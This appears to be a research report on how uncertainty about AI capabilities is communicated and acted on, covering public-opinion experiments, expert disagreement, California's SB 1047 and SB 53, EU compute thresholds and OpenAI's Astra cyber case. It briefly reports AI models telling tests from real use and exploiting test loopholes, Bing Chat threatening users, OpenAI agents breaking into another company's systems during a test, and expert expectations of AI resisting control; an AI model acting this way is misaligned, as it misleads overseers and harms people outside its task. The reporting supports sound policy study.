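Reporting disagreement among scientists seems to do more damage than reporting a range, at least on environmental questions. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied what they read about how much scientists agreed. Reading about even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for action on it. Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people normally assume scientists are almost unanimous, so hearing that a large majority agrees can still disappoint them.

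*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found a similar pattern across 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower belief in a claim or lower credibility, came from experiments about disagreement or conflicting evidence. Disagreement never had a positive effect, while ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

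That last finding makes ranges look slightly better than they are. Gustafson and Rice mainly looked at whether each experiment found a positive effect, a negative one or none, so they could miss a loss of trust too small for single experiments to detect. Van der Bles and colleagues found such a loss when they pooled their data. Averaging results across the whole field would be difficult, though, because researchers do not agree on what to measure. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) identified 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies.

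The effect of disagreement may also be small. *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared several kinds of uncertainty in an experiment with 2,247 Americans. Participants read a simulated news article about climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food, or injuries from vibrating farm machinery. Uncertainty usually made no significant difference, and disagreement only occasionally had a small negative effect. About 150 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed other small effects.

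### When nobody has tested a claim

Gustafson and Rice use the term "deficient uncertainty" for a known gap in knowledge, the closest category in this research to "nobody has tested it". In their 2019 experiment, they expressed it with phrases such as "although much remains unknown and more research is still needed". The earlier results they summarise are mixed. In one study, admitting the known limitations of a piece of research raised ratings of trustworthiness. In another, emphasising the obstacles to research lowered Republicans' opinion of the field but not Democrats'.

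All of these messages describe a gap in the evidence for some finding. A reader who learns that nobody has tested a model has no finding to start from and has to guess, and the guess may well depend on how the reader thinks AI works. Someone who thinks programmers write everything an AI system does could reasonably argue that nobody wrote a program for breaking into networks, so the model can't do it. Someone who knows that abilities come from training would have less reason to feel safe. None of the experiments described here tested this, but a wrong picture of AI probably does the most harm when the reader has no test result to correct it.

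### Warnings about AI

Experiments on messages about AI have mostly varied how alarming the message is and how soon it says the danger will come. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The three experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

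The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The strongest evidence of a reduction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Every group in that experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

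*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments are evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from AI's present harms, but leave open whether the warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. Parliaments have more trouble than individuals attending to two issues at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim largely unsupported for institutions too, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. This is reassuring, but it can't show how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings.

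Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and communications groups, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The ratings of present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments fit that argument, though people can be concerned about a harm without supporting a law to address it.

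In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many occupations to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. An earlier date generally did not make the 2,440 participants more concerned about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reproduces the abstract of their article. It also did not increase their support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Taken together, the groups given a date were more concerned about unemployment than the group given none, but no more supportive of any policy.

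Taken separately, only the group that read 2060 was significantly more worried. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers suggest that people found the distant date more credible. Each group saw a single year, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a range such as "between 2026 and 2060".

It seems odd that a message can raise concern and leave policy views where they were, because the two go together in surveys. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that perceived risk and trust predicted Americans' support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. One explanation is that the messages are weak. Suppose a message raises concern by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of concern raises support for a policy by 0.4. The message then raises support by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 standard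 deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about

2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04² = 9,800

people in each group, and Menon and Zhang had about 610. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a small effect on policy views, though an effect of that size would be little use to a campaign. The survey correlation may also have another cause, such as a general distrust of technology companies.

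A longer argument might do more than a few headlines, but its effect is harder to isolate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Before and after the talk, they rated the existential risk from AI and how much priority it deserved. They chose to attend, so they may not react as the wider public would. A before-and-after survey of one audience also can't separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to agree with the speakers.

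A limited search found no experiment in which researchers told participants how much AI experts agree and then measured the participants' concern, trust or support for regulation.

### What AI experts disagree about

Anyone designing such an experiment would first have to describe the experts' disagreement accurately, which is difficult. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Field cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Averaging their estimates would give a figure near 50%, which would suggest that experts are very unsure when both of these researchers are very sure.

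Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people will always be able to switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation. The "tool" view partly resembles the public's picture of AI as ordinary software, but an expert can hold it while knowing that nobody wrote the model's rules.

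The camps overlap more than a headline about divided experts would suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field thinks many people are sceptical because they have not encountered the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than humans), 15% thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

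The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only about 25 people counted as familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is roughly four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and safety researchers learn these terms at work. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

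Field also gave each respondent one of four articles to read. Three warned about technology, and one was an ordinary news story about AI. He found no significant change in respondents' views, which he thinks may mean their worldviews were settled. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per article, which is too few to detect anything but a large change.

Some disagreements about AI have little to do with what it can do, so testing a model's abilities would not settle them. Some speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing opinions, argue that humanity responds only to immediate crises and so will act too late. Others argue that fiction has taught people to fear AI.

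The company with the network test should therefore say more than "experts disagree." It could write that specialists accept the 40% success rate on simulated networks but disagree about whether the model would do as well against a real security team. Readers could then see which part is established and what evidence might resolve the disagreement.

### From climate and statistics to AI, and from the public to officials

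The finding about ranges probably applies fairly well to AI, since it held for figures on tigers, unemployment, migration and COVID-19. Trust in the source may carry over less well. The unemployment and migration figures came from government statisticians, whom readers of the BBC story already trusted, while AI companies often publish tests of products they want to sell. Some readers might welcome a company's range as an admission of uncertainty, while others might see it as a way of hiding a bad result.

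Results on climate change are a weaker guide to how people respond to disagreement about AI. Aklin and Urpelainen's explanation depends on people assuming that scientists nearly all agree. It is unclear whether the public assumes this about AI. Experts have argued about it in public for years, so another report of disagreement may not surprise anyone. Sceptics are also a small minority in climate research, whereas on many questions about AI each side has substantial support among experts.

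Expert disagreement might raise or lower support for action, depending on which side made the original claim. In the environmental experiment, dissent weakened the claim that a problem existed, and support for action fell. If a company claims that its model is safe and some experts disagree, their dissent could instead increase support for regulation.

None of the experiments described here sampled officials. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports what officials thought in 2022 and 2023, but an opinion survey cannot show how they would respond to differently worded evidence. Officials do have to interpret probability words, because intelligence services often prefer words to numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% in NATO's guidance and 66–100% in the climate panel's, so a minister who reads both kinds of report has to remember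 two definitions.

Unlike participants in an experiment, officials can also ask where a range came from, or call in two experts and find out what they disagree about. A newspaper reader who learns that nobody has tested a model can only decide how much to worry, but a minister can ask the AI Security Institute to test it.

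## How governments and companies have acted on uncertain capability claims

A minister who asks the AI Security Institute to test a model still has to decide what to do until the results arrive, and what to do if they are unclear. Suppose an AI system might cause a harm that would cost 100, and a precaution against it costs 2 (in millions of pounds, say). The precaution is worth buying if

probability of the harm × share of the harm it prevents × 100 > 2

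If the precaution prevents all the harm, it is worth taking whenever the probability is above 2%. If it prevents only a quarter of the harm, the probability must be above 8%. An estimate of 5% therefore supports acting in the first case, where the precaution saves 5 on average, but not in the second, where it saves 1.25.

An opponent of the precaution might object that the 5% is only a guess, and a supporter might reply that nobody can prove the system safe. Neither remark settles the matter. If the probability could be anywhere between 3% and 7%, the fully effective precaution is still worth buying and the weak one still isn't. Research that narrowed the range would change neither decision, but research on how well the precautions work might change both. (The sum treats a catastrophe as a large bill. Someone who thinks the harm is much worse than that can raise the 100, which lowers both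 thresholds.)

Governments and companies rarely publish numbers like these, but the records of their decisions often show which number people were arguing about.

### California's veto and the law that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

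Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His other objection was that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

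Of the objections, only the demand for a trajectory analysis is mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. The others are about how much harm the bill would prevent and what it would cost. Legislators had much the same evidence, and they passed the bill with strong majorities in both chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill*. Politics may also have influenced the veto. Several technology companies opposed the bill, as did two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener rejected any implication that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence.

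Newsom then asked three experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a report on how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of the new evidence therefore came from companies' own statements about what they expected soon or could not rule out. Some experts still thought the less established risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months.

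Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers publish more about their models, outsiders check developers' claims, the law protect whistleblowers, and a government system collect reports of harm. They took no position on any bill.

Newsom signed a second bill from Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for developers of the most advanced models: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Duquesne Law's *California Governor Signs Groundbreaking Bill on Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

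Both the evidence and the bill had changed by the time Newsom signed the law, so his signature doesn't show that better evidence changed his mind. A statement from the California Governor's Office (2025) links the law to the experts' report, and the legislature cited the report in the text of the law. But Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. Suppose a milder precaution costs 0.5 instead of 2 and still prevents a quarter of the harm. It is worth taking above a probability of 2%, compared with 8% for the costlier one. A governor whose estimate stayed at 5% all year could sensibly reject the first bill and sign the second.

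SB 53 was easier for companies to accept. According to a later release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it wrote into law safety commitments that leading developers had already made voluntarily. Amendments recorded in a California State Assembly analysis narrowed the bill further, for instance by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

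SB 53, which Newsom signed, still concentrates on large developers, a weakness he had criticised in the first bill. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law gives lighter duties to developers that make less than $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general thresholds based on company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build highly influential models. Newsom's objection about small models therefore cannot have been decisive by itself, and the legislature did not adopt all of the experts' advice.

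### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

European legislators also had to decide which models to regulate before anyone could test them. The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". By default, a model falls into this category if its training compute, the number of calculations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations for each weight and each token of text. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need roughly

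6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

calculations, which is just over the European threshold. With half as many weights it would be well under. Neither figure shows whether the model can break into a computer network. President Biden's executive order, which his successor rescinded, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The same model would have been above one line and below the other, so neither line can mark the point at which models become dangerous.

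Compute has practical advantages as a basis for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and so has time to prepare for its legal duties. Data centre operators may also be able to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues point to a New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, an approach that can lead to widespread non-compliance.

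Compute is a poor measure of risk, though, and may be getting worse. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer calculations, and developers increasingly improve results by letting a model do more computing when it answers, which the training figure leaves out. Training compute also doesn't reflect how many people use a model. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend compute only as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. The AI Act partly follows this approach by letting regulators also consider test results and the number of users, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A scientific panel can alert regulators to risky models below the compute threshold.

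Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend compute thresholds more strongly in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. If the rule only requires developers to register their models, including a harmless one just creates some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good answer to companies that complain of being caught by mistake. It doesn't address Newsom's worry about small, dangerous models that the rule misses, although such a rule can still be better than none.

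The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the think tank BISI on the international report of the same name.

### The "evidence dilemma" and the range to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared assessment of what AI can do. It grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful if they act on thin evidence, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

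The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The report's summary attaches no probabilities to these paths, so a minister can't use them directly to calculate which precautions are worthwhile. The minister can still ask which measures would be worth having in all three cases. A system for reporting incidents probably would be, but an expensive new agency might look wasteful if progress stopped.

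The first edition, published in January 2025, said experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. Another year of research hardly narrowed that disagreement, but it did show more about what existing systems could do. AI agents could by then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A government can therefore learn a good deal about present models in months, but it may wait a long time if it postpones a decision until it can predict 2030.

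Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Waiting for more evidence is therefore less attractive than the dilemma suggests, since later evidence may be more plentiful but less reliable.

The report's influence on policy is clearest in California. Bommasani and colleagues quoted the first edition's account of the dilemma and relied on it to describe AI's capabilities and risks. The California legislature then cited their report in SB 53. These citations show how the ideas reached the legislature, but not that the ideas changed any legislator's vote.

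### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Most researchers who argue about "evidence-based AI policy" think that some laws let a government act and learn at the same time, but they disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it goes beyond such laws.

In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people already face from older technology such as search engines. A high standard is sensible for costly or irreversible measures, because a government that bans something on weak evidence may get little for its money.

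Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people but may miss its subtler associations. A record of success is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded. A government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect the risks that nobody has been able or willing to study.

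Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". One recent example they quote is Martin Casado. After telling the Senate that the black box problem was solved, he argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks. Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its authors had industry connections. Those connections are a reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't make it wrong. The history shows that people can use a demand for evidence to stall, but not that Bommasani and his co-authors were doing so.

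Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as the ban in the UK's superintelligence bill. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents or document whether they can shut a system down. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence.

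The sum from the beginning can show when they are right. Suppose the 5% estimate is really a coin toss between a harmless model and one with a 10% chance of causing the harm. At 5% the weak precaution wasn't worth buying. At 10% it saves 2.5 for a cost of 2, a gain of 0.5. A test that reveals which model it is would lead to that gain half the time, so it is worth up to

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

A reporting rule that reliably provides this information is therefore worth adopting if its burden is 0.1, even though the precaution itself isn't yet worth taking. It would not be worth adopting if the burden were 1. Casper and colleagues consider the burden light, partly because leading developers have already promised to do much of this, but this is less clear for smaller companies.

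The California report, with Bommasani as a lead writer, came out four months after Casper and colleagues' paper. In it, Bommasani and colleagues accept much of that paper's argument. They count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, so that nobody has to wait for observed harm. As an example, they note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They recommend several of the measures that Casper and colleagues list, and they use the histories of tobacco and oil to argue for independent checks, though they state that they do not assume AI companies share those industries' motives. They also discuss the objection that companies may publish a great deal without changing anything, and reply that clear standards and a plan for using the information would help.

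The two sides now differ fairly little. Casper and colleagues thanked Bommasani for discussions, and Casper and Bommasani are both in the writing group for the 2026 international report. SB 53 consists mainly of process rules, so both sides' arguments support something like it. The two sides would be more likely to disagree about a costly substantive measure against a danger nobody has observed. Casper and colleagues say weak evidence is a legitimate reason to delay such a measure, but not necessarily a decisive one.

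More information will not help regulators much if the companies they regulate control it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on US federal AI policy, describes "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. It distinguishes issue advocates, who offer evidence for a policy they already favour, from honest brokers, who present diverse views and widen the choice. Even a regulator that receives many safety reports needs staff who can tell which of these kinds of evidence each one contains.

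### "Cannot rule out" at OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. A model counts as critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

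The phrase "cannot rule out" could describe a 3% chance or a 90% chance, but OpenAI still acted on it. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Newsom had wanted better evidence of danger before he would accept a law, whereas the framework required OpenAI to take precautions until it had better evidence of safety.

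In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Its later post, *Path to Astra* (2026), links a two-week pause in some training to the incident. The requirement to monitor all of Astra's work with tools dates from the finding of 7 August. It is harder to say whether the incident or the finding kept the company's largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

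The precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. In separate tests led by experts, it turned new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks.

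Two days later, OpenAI released the model. It had slowed down when it was unsure of the danger and went ahead once it was convinced. This is consistent if the decision depended on how much harm the safeguards would prevent, which is how OpenAI explained it. In its tests Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves a gap for a persistent attacker. If ten attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, at least one would get past the refusals with a probability of

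1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Besides refusals, OpenAI used automatic filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. But OpenAI itself judged these safeguards sufficient, and it stood to profit from the release.

### Causes, companies and governments

The records of these cases show the order of events and the reasons people gave, but not what would have happened if someone had stated the uncertainty differently. The experiments on ranges and hedges could isolate the effect of wording on individual readers' trust, but no one can rerun the California legislature's decision with different wording.

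The Astra finding probably caused some of OpenAI's restrictions, because the company imposed them within a day, applied them to that model in particular, and was following a policy it had first published in December 2023. But OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, so it may have responded more strongly than it would have a year earlier. California's change of course is much harder to explain, because the evidence, the bill and the politics all changed during the same year. Still, California shows that people can respond differently to the same uncertainty, since its legislature and governor reached opposite conclusions within weeks of each other.

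These cases may also not be typical, because people remember warnings that led to action, and a company that could not rule out a danger and did nothing would have little reason to announce it. Nobody knows, therefore, how often "cannot rule out" leads to restraint. Drafts, internal messages and testimony from employees would help answer that, and SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may eventually make some of them public.

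OpenAI's restraint is also poor evidence of how a government would respond to the same warning. OpenAI could act overnight because it was deciding only about its own model, and it could lift the restrictions just as freely. In August it said it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and no legislature has to approve the change. California took a year to get from a veto to a signature, but SB 53 also applies to OpenAI's competitors, and a company can't repeal it. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which at least lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did.
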